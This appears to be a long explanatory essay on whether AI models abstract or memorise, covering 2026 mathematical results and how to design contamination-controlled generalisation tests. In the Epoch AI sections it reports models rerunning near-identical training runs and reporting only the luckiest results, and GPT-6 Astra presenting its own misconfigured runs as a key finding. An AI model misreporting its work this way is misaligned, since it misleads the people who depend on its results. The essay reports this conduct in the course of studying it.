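An operator turns each list into another. It is linear, so it preserves addition and scaling, and bounded, so there is a limit to how much it can stretch a list. One example is the shift, which moves every number one place along and puts a 0 at the front. It turns any list that begins with 0 into another that begins with 0, so those lists form an invariant subspace, meaning that the operator never takes a list out of it. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on this space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the one containing only the zero list. A subspace is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its lists.

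It helps to restate the problem. Start with any nonzero list x and apply T repeatedly to get x, Tx, T²x and so on. All combinations of these lists, together with their limits, form a closed invariant subspace. An operator has only the trivial ones exactly when these combinations come as close as you like to every list y, whatever the starting point:

$$\text{for all } x \neq 0,\ y,\ \varepsilon > 0 \text{ there is a polynomial } p \text{ with } \|p(T)x - y\| < \varepsilon$$

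The shift fails this condition because a list that begins with 0 can never come close to one that begins with 1. A counterexample has to mix every list thoroughly enough to leave no such gap.

Both this restatement and the idea of building a counterexample were standard. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators without nontrivial closed invariant subspaces on infinite-dimensional spaces other than Hilbert space. Read's example used a space where the length of a list is the sum of the sizes of its entries. Neither construction settled the question for Hilbert space, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes and lists also have angles between them.

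The new operator consists of many small shifting blocks. Go Check Yourself confirmed in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that the formal theorem concerns Hilbert space rather than one of the easier spaces, and three separate proof checkers accepted it. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has published a walkthrough of what Badea calls the coupled-block construction.

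Shifts are among the oldest examples in this field, so the parts were familiar, but nobody had a way to join them that works in Hilbert space. Whether the new way of joining them counts as a new method or a clever combination of old ones depends on how finely one divides the steps, and checking correctness can't settle the question.

Recall is a particularly poor explanation for this result, because a model that repeated the most recent claims in the literature would have given the wrong answer. Two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo, claimed to prove that every such operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace.

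### Disputes over where the ideas came from

A new method is evidence of a model's abilities only if the model found it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which about 10,000 of its agents had found in 88 hours. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. As Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had given its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

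If Buckmaster is right, people may have chosen the promising approach and the agents carried it through, whereas OpenAI's account credits the agents with both. Either way, the agents had no published proof to recall. Even a small hint can matter, since it can show the solver which of many approaches to pursue. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it.

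The other dispute concerns published work. In October, OpenAI's models proved that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the committee of outside experts who accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. At least part of the proof therefore extended an approach that people had developed, as most human proofs of famous theorems do.

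### Research tasks where models reused old ideas

Models have been less successful at research without a precise statement to prove. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not trained on the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips.

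Fable 5 did not really improve on the starting method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying earlier methods it had learned. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results.

Newer models had probably trained on the paper and had memorised details of it, so they did not need to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but it fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. These models had trouble making a known idea work, so a lack of new ideas was not the only obstacle. The experiment used only one invention, so it can't show how often models would fail to match others.

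Epoch also gives models tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

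Reusing ideas can't be the whole problem, since OpenAI's solutions with Sauer's trick reused ideas too. The difference may be the feedback. A proof either works or has a gap that someone can point to, but no program can detect that a model's research plan is dull or that the model has missed the main finding. In an earlier round that supports this explanation, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

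### Brilliant proofs and basic mistakes

The same model can succeed at very hard problems and fail at much easier ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems. But in one of Epoch's tasks, it set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5 helped refute the Jacobian conjecture but couldn't improve a training method.

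Problems that are hard for people aren't necessarily far from the training data. A physics calculation may be hard because few people know both the theory and the numerical techniques it requires, but a model has trained on papers about both. A chess position with pieces on random squares involves only rules that a beginner knows, yet it resembles few recorded games.

Another part is that a solver with a reliable checker can afford to fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

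$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 63% chance of finding the proof at least once in 1,000 attempts. The checker then picks out the attempt that works. Someone who asks the same model once has only the 0.1% chance. The 63% figure is probably too high, because attempts by one model tend to fail for the same reasons.

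Huge numbers of attempts don't explain most of OpenAI's October results, though. Each result took an average of about three hours of computing on the company's ordinary ChatGPT Pro service, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. They conclude that OpenAI did not use 10,000 agents on each problem, the number it had used on Navier–Stokes.

Comparing models from different years also exaggerates the contrast. Most of the failures on altered maths questions and scrambled alphabets involved models from 2024 or earlier, which often answered without written reasoning. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds that newer models are still uneven, but no longer mainly because of simple errors.

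### Which results reach the public

Published successes show what models can do, but not how often they succeed. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced 372 results, a success rate of about 9%, or 6% if only full solutions count. That rate is very high for problems nobody had solved, but a reader who saw only the 372 papers could easily think the model rarely fails. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of problems. OpenAI had reported 45% in an earlier announcement.

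In August 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude didn't prove it but improved a longstanding result on how many zeros of the Riemann zeta function satisfy the hypothesis. Claude was at first sceptical of its own finding and reached the result after some encouraging prompts. The result was new mathematics, but it also depended on a person judging that the attempt was worth continuing.

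Collections of failures are selective too. Some test designers discard every question that current models can answer, and people are more likely to share a model's absurd mistakes than its correct answers. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could already solve, so the 98% score on their test describes typical calculations of this kind better than a score on a test designed to be hard for models would, although the physicists still chose which problems to send in.

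## How to design a test that separates abstraction from memorisation

The proofs and calculations of 2026 show that models can do far more than repeat stored answers. But people chose the problems, and nobody could vary what a model had trained on. An experiment can control both. The studies of altered maths problems, unfamiliar alphabets and chess positions each left open other explanations that a better test has to rule out.

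### What each explanation predicts

Suppose researchers invent a rule called the front flip, which reverses everything before the largest number in a list, so 4 7 2 9 5 1 becomes 2 7 4 9 5 1. They put solved examples into a model's training data. In 90% of them the largest number comes fourth, and in the rest it comes third or fifth. The model could get most of these right by always reversing the first three items, a shortcut about as reliable as the word-overlap cue was in natural language inference.

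The test then varies the surface and the rule separately. Some questions use numbers, as in training, and others use months, with the latest month of the year in place of the largest number. Some ask for the front flip and others for the back flip, a new rule that reverses everything after the largest item. Every question states in words which rule to apply.

| Questions | Memorisation | Shortcut | Abstraction |
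|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar surface, familiar rule (numbers, front flip) | Right only for lists with a copy in training | Right only if the largest number is fourth | Right |
| New surface, familiar rule (months, front flip) | Wrong | Right only if the latest month is fourth | Right |
| Familiar surface, new rule (numbers, back flip) | Gives the front-flip answer for lists with a copy, otherwise wrong | Wrong, because it still reverses the first three items | Right |
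| New surface, new rule (months, back flip) | Wrong | Wrong, for the same reason | Right |

A wrong answer can be as informative as a right one when the correct rule and the shortcut produce different answers. For 4 1 6 3 9 2, the front flip gives 3 6 1 4 9 2 (the first four numbers reversed) and the shortcut gives 6 1 4 3 9 2 (the first three reversed), so researchers can tell which one a model used.

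Some evidence supports the memorisation prediction in the third row. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) put test questions into the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. One of the tests, WinoGrande, contains pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences unrelated to their training data, as they would if they repeated the stored answer.

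A model may fail the two rows with a new rule even if it learned the front flip as a general rule, because one sentence may not be enough to teach it the back flip. Researchers should therefore ask the questions in those rows both with and without worked examples, which greatly improved GPT-4's performance in base 9. The second row is a clearer test of whether the trained rule is abstract.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) raises the more basic problem that no finite number of right answers establishes that a solver has acquired a rule. The table can therefore only rule out the alternatives it lists. The paper proposes testing separately whether a model can form a general function and whether it can apply that function to new cases. Here, researchers could ask the model to write the front flip as a short program, then run the program on thousands of lists. But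 a correct program doesn't prove that the model can apply the rule itself, as the Tower of Hanoi programs showed.

### Keeping the test items out of training

The training data has to be searchable, because otherwise nobody can be sure that a question is new. The search has to compare meaning, since the published filters missed most of the duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data. Before training their models, Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents that matched their test items, so they had a good idea of how many copies of each item a model would receive.

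An invented rule makes contamination less likely. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses programming puzzles with their own syntax and solution strategies for this reason. But an invented rule can still resemble a known one. A search for the front flip would turn up pancake sorting, a classic programming exercise that reverses the front of a list up to and including the largest item. A model that recalled this exercise would turn 4 7 2 9 5 1 into 9 2 7 4 5 1. Researchers could recognise that mistake, and they should choose another rule if it were common.

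Researchers should keep a range of cases out of training as well as changing the wording and numbers, because a shortcut can still work after those changes. For example, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) describes a task in which models are trained to shift a sequence by one to five places and tested on shifts of six to ten. For the front flip, no training list should have its largest number in sixth place. A model that has learned only what to do when that number is third, fourth or fifth will then fail on lists where it is sixth.

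### Making the versions equally hard

If the new version of a question is also harder, a drop in accuracy is weak evidence about abstraction. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic, for example, make its questions harder. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) has a similar problem. It asked models to design simple machines that accept only certain strings of symbols. The models succeeded when the strings had to meet simple conditions on position, but failed when the task added restrictions on order. The paper attributes this difference to models retrieving familiar patterns, but the second task also had more conditions to satisfy.

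In the list test, each number list can be paired with a list of months in the same order. For example, 4 1 6 3 9 2 becomes April, January, June, March, September, February. Months may still be harder to compare than numbers, so people should solve the same items. If people also lose 5 points on months, a model's 5-point drop doesn't show that it depends unusually heavily on numbers.

People and models should also get the same instructions, the same examples and the same chance to write down intermediate steps. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) criticises an earlier comparison on grammar in which people received context that the models did not.

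Several people should check the wording before any model answers, so that a model's mistakes can't influence which questions they call ambiguous. The dispute over irrelevant clauses in maths problems shows why this matters. Each rule being tested also needs more than one wording. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to five models, counting one model with and without reasoning as two. They wrote almost every rule in three ways and assigned the wordings at random across 50 runs per model. The correct output went against common patterns in ordinary text, and the prompts contained no sample outputs. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model. The researchers present this as proof that such abstraction exists, not as a measure of how often it occurs.

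### Measuring the other skills a question requires

A comprehension check for the list test would ask which of six months comes latest in the year. Other short tests would measure auxiliary demands, such as copying a list without errors and reversing five items. If a model gets these three tasks right 97%, 99% and 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should be able to apply the rule about 94% of the time:

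$$0.97 \times 0.99 \times 0.98 \approx 0.94$$

A score of 92% would leave little to explain, whereas 50% would suggest the model has trouble with the rule itself. But the short tests have to test the skills the task requires. In the dispute over letter strings, GPT-4 could name the next letter but often couldn't report how two letters were related.

Two studies of unusual programming languages show how much an auxiliary demand can matter. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five leading models 80 standard programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the unusual languages were between 0% and 11%. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) then tested agents that could edit files and run code. GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems across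 four of the languages.

One of these languages is Brainfuck, in which every command is a single symbol. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus directly wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program that failed, then wrote a Python program that generated a working version of 24,500 characters. When the researchers banned this method, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4 and from 64 to 27 for Opus.

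Much of the difficulty was therefore in keeping track of a long string of symbols, not in finding an algorithm. But the two studies used different models, and the agents could test their programs as often as they liked, so writing Python doesn't explain the whole improvement.

Auxiliary demands can also distort comparisons between models. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) found that more demanding test formats lowered scores on four kinds of task, especially for models with fewer parameters and less training data. A large model might therefore beat a small one on the front flip only because it is better at copying lists.

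### Training sets that differ only in near copies

With a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3, researchers can also control how familiar each question is. Suppose they generate 1,600 test lists of six numbers, with the largest number in the same places as in training. They choose 800 at random to have near copies in the training data. A near copy contains the same list in a differently worded question, perhaps about a row of numbered boxes. They then continue training the same model on four different sets:

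| Training set | Varied examples of the front flip | Near copies of test lists | Near copies of other lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No copies | 20,000 | 0 | 12,800 |
| 4 copies | 20,000 | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| 16 copies | 20,000 | 12,800 | 0 |

Ordinary text fills the space in the first set. The other three each contain 32,800 examples of the rule, so extra examples can't explain why one model does better than another, as they could in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment with murder mysteries. The near copies of other lists also keep the amount of repetition roughly equal.

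Wei and colleagues similarly assigned each item a random number of copies between 0 and 256. A single copy was enough to raise accuracy on some tests. Accuracy on items without copies mostly stayed the same, and a model trained on paraphrases of MMLU questions still failed to answer the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, found large gains on unseen items after fine-tuning on worked solutions. The two studies differ in the stage of training and in whether the data included reasoning, so the list experiment should include examples with and without written steps.

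Such experiments are starting to need less compute because several can share a training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model with ten experiments in the same run and found almost no interference between them. Together the experiments changed 1.8% of the training data, and the original model served as the baseline. Adding four copies of a test question to the data raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, and adding 144 copies raised it by 19. They also released software for continuing the training of OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 models.

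Running the list experiment by continuing to train an existing model would exaggerate the effect of near copies that appeared early in a model's training. Wei and colleagues found that models forgot items that appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered those from the last quarter especially well.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model gets 90% of a benchmark's original questions right, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop on altered versions, at the usual 5% significance level. If they treat the altered score as exact and ignore the fact that the questions come in pairs, the number of original questions they need is

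$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.03^2} \approx 784$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. By the same formula, the 100 original questions in GSM-Symbolic gave an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

Pairing by template makes the comparison more precise, because subtracting one score from the other for each template removes the difficulty that both versions share. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for one model on two versions of each template:

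$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The two z values are the 1.96 and 0.84 from before, and δ is the drop to detect. ω² measures how much the true difference between versions varies from template to template. The σ² terms measure how much the model's answers to the same question vary, and K is the number of answers to each version.

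Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. On MATH-500, the uncertainty from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the models' varying answers. The table applies the first finding to two versions of a question and assumes that the ratio in the second is exactly one half:

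| Design | Variance | Original questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Altered score treated as exact, no pairing | 0.090 | 780 |
| Two unrelated sets, one answer per question | 0.203 | 1,770 in each set |
| Paired by template, one answer per version | 0.090 | 780 |
| Paired by template, ten answers per version | 0.025 | 220 |

With pairing, researchers don't have to treat the altered score as exact, and averaging ten answers reduces the number of templates needed by almost three quarters. These figures depend on results for pairs of different models, so researchers should first estimate the variances in a small trial.

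Generating more versions of the same templates doesn't replace having more templates. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for this grouping. Miller also advises against reducing noise by making a model always choose its most probable token. The model would then always get a question right if it previously did so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it previously got it right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the variance between questions.

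### Separating the effects of copies and practice

The list experiment can estimate how much near copies help by comparing two changes in accuracy. Suppose it produced these invented results:

| Training set | 800 lists chosen for copies | 800 other lists | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 50% | 50% | 62% |
| No copies | 82% | 82% | 64% |
| 16 copies | 95% | 83% | 64% |

The difference-in-differences estimate is the change for the lists with copies minus the change for the lists without:

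$$D_{\text{copies}} = (95 - 82) - (83 - 82) = 12 \text{ points}$$

The near copies therefore raised accuracy by 12 points on the lists they matched. With one answer per list, the standard error would be about 2 points. That error includes only the variation from the choice of lists. Two models trained on the same data can also differ by chance, so the researchers should repeat each training run.

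*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to estimate memorisation from versions of a single model saved during training. It assumes that the trained and untrained items would have followed parallel trends if the model had not trained on either, and that an item has no effect before the model trains on it. Random assignment makes the first assumption reasonable in the list experiment. Near copies of an item earlier in the data would violate the second.

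A second estimate compares the gain from practice with the gain on the control benchmark:

$$D_{\text{control}} = (82 - 50) - (64 - 62) = 30 \text{ points}$$

The control could be a set of other list rules. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend using a control on which the model scores well above chance, though their own control for murder mysteries didn't meet this standard. At 62%, the score here has room to rise or fall. A gain of 30 points beyond the control would mean that the model had mostly improved at the front flip rather than at list problems in general. That is compatible with abstraction, because someone who learns one rule perfectly needn't get better at others. The lists with the largest number in sixth place and the lists of months would show whether the model had learned the rule or a shortcut. The estimated gain beyond the control is also less reliable, because it assumes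 that general improvement would raise both scores by the same number of points.

### Fixing the predictions in advance

The researchers should publish their predictions before they run the test, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. Mirzadeh's group and their critics disagreed about how much variation to expect only after the scores were public. For the list test, the researchers might predict that a model that has learned the abstraction will drop less than 3 points on months and on lists with the largest number in sixth place, while a model that relies on the shortcut will score near zero on the sixth-place lists.

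To confirm the first prediction, the whole confidence interval for the drop has to lie within the 3-point limit. A finding of "no significant drop" is not enough, since a small test can easily miss a real drop. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets such limits in advance. The method also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and includes cases with a known effect. For the front flip, a suitable case would be a model deliberately trained to memorise the lists. If the test didn't detect the memorisation in that model, researchers couldn't trust its results on other models.

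### What outsiders can do with closed models

Nobody outside the company can search a closed model's training data or choose how many copies of an item it contains, so outsiders can't estimate how those copies affected the model during its original training. They also usually can't use the memorisation check by Tiwari and colleagues, which takes less compute but requires both random samples from the model's training distribution and the probabilities the model gives to passages.

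Researchers can write new questions. *Beyond Memorization* includes 60 hand-designed problems, some based on mazes or chess openings, and people checked that its new problems did not appear in public problem collections, textbooks or course materials. Such a check can't cover a company's private or synthetic data. Keeping the questions secret helps only until researchers send them to the company's servers, so the first run gives the safest results.

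If a company releases a model but not its training data, outsiders can fine-tune one copy on a clean set and another on a contaminated set, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Qwen models. Any earlier exposure affects both copies, so the difference between them still measures the effect of the added duplicates, but not how much of the original model's score came from memorisation.

Finding duplicates of the test items in the training data requires the developer's help. The developer could search its training data for passages that match the test items in meaning and report how many it found, or let an independent auditor do so. This count would be much more informative than a statement that the data had passed a filter, but it would not measure the duplicates' effect on the model. To measure that, the developer would have to train a comparable model without them.

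### Distance without an agreed measure

One objection to all such tests is that "far from the training data" has no agreed meaning. *At the Edge of Understanding*, for example, calls typing errors, unusual styles and prompts designed to get round safety training "out-of-distribution", though they have little in common.

Some subjects have a usable measure of how far a test item is from a model's training data. For chess, Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games and looked up the positions in a database. Coverage was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces on the board. But there is no way to tell whether such a position is further from the training data than a list of months.

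The list experiment avoids part of this problem because it compares the same questions with 0, 4 and 16 near copies in training, so researchers don't need to know how far a list is from everything else in the data. But the difference between numbers and months still has no unit. The result can show that a model's rule extends to months, but not how far it would extend beyond them. To find out, researchers can only try more kinds of objects, and they shouldn't compare a 5-point drop on months with a 5-point drop in chess as if the two changes were equally large.

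### Whether wide training makes the distinction unimportant

Another objection is that shallow generalisation is good enough in practice if developers train models on every common task. This is often true for single questions. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of familiar questions right and 40% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of users' questions are unfamiliar, it still gets 98.7% of all questions right.

The difference is much larger in long tasks. The same model would complete 50 familiar steps in a row about 95% of the time. If one of the 50 is unfamiliar, and the model can't recover from a mistake, its chance of success falls to 38%. Some tasks also can't be in the training data, such as work in a company's private programming language or on a problem nobody has solved.

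The Brainfuck experiments support both sides. Wide training helped the strongest agents, because they could turn an unfamiliar task into a Python problem. But they still had to work out how to generate correct Brainfuck, and weaker agents couldn't do so even when told the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 problems both with and without the description of the strategy, but solved 64 when given a library of ready-made Python helper code.
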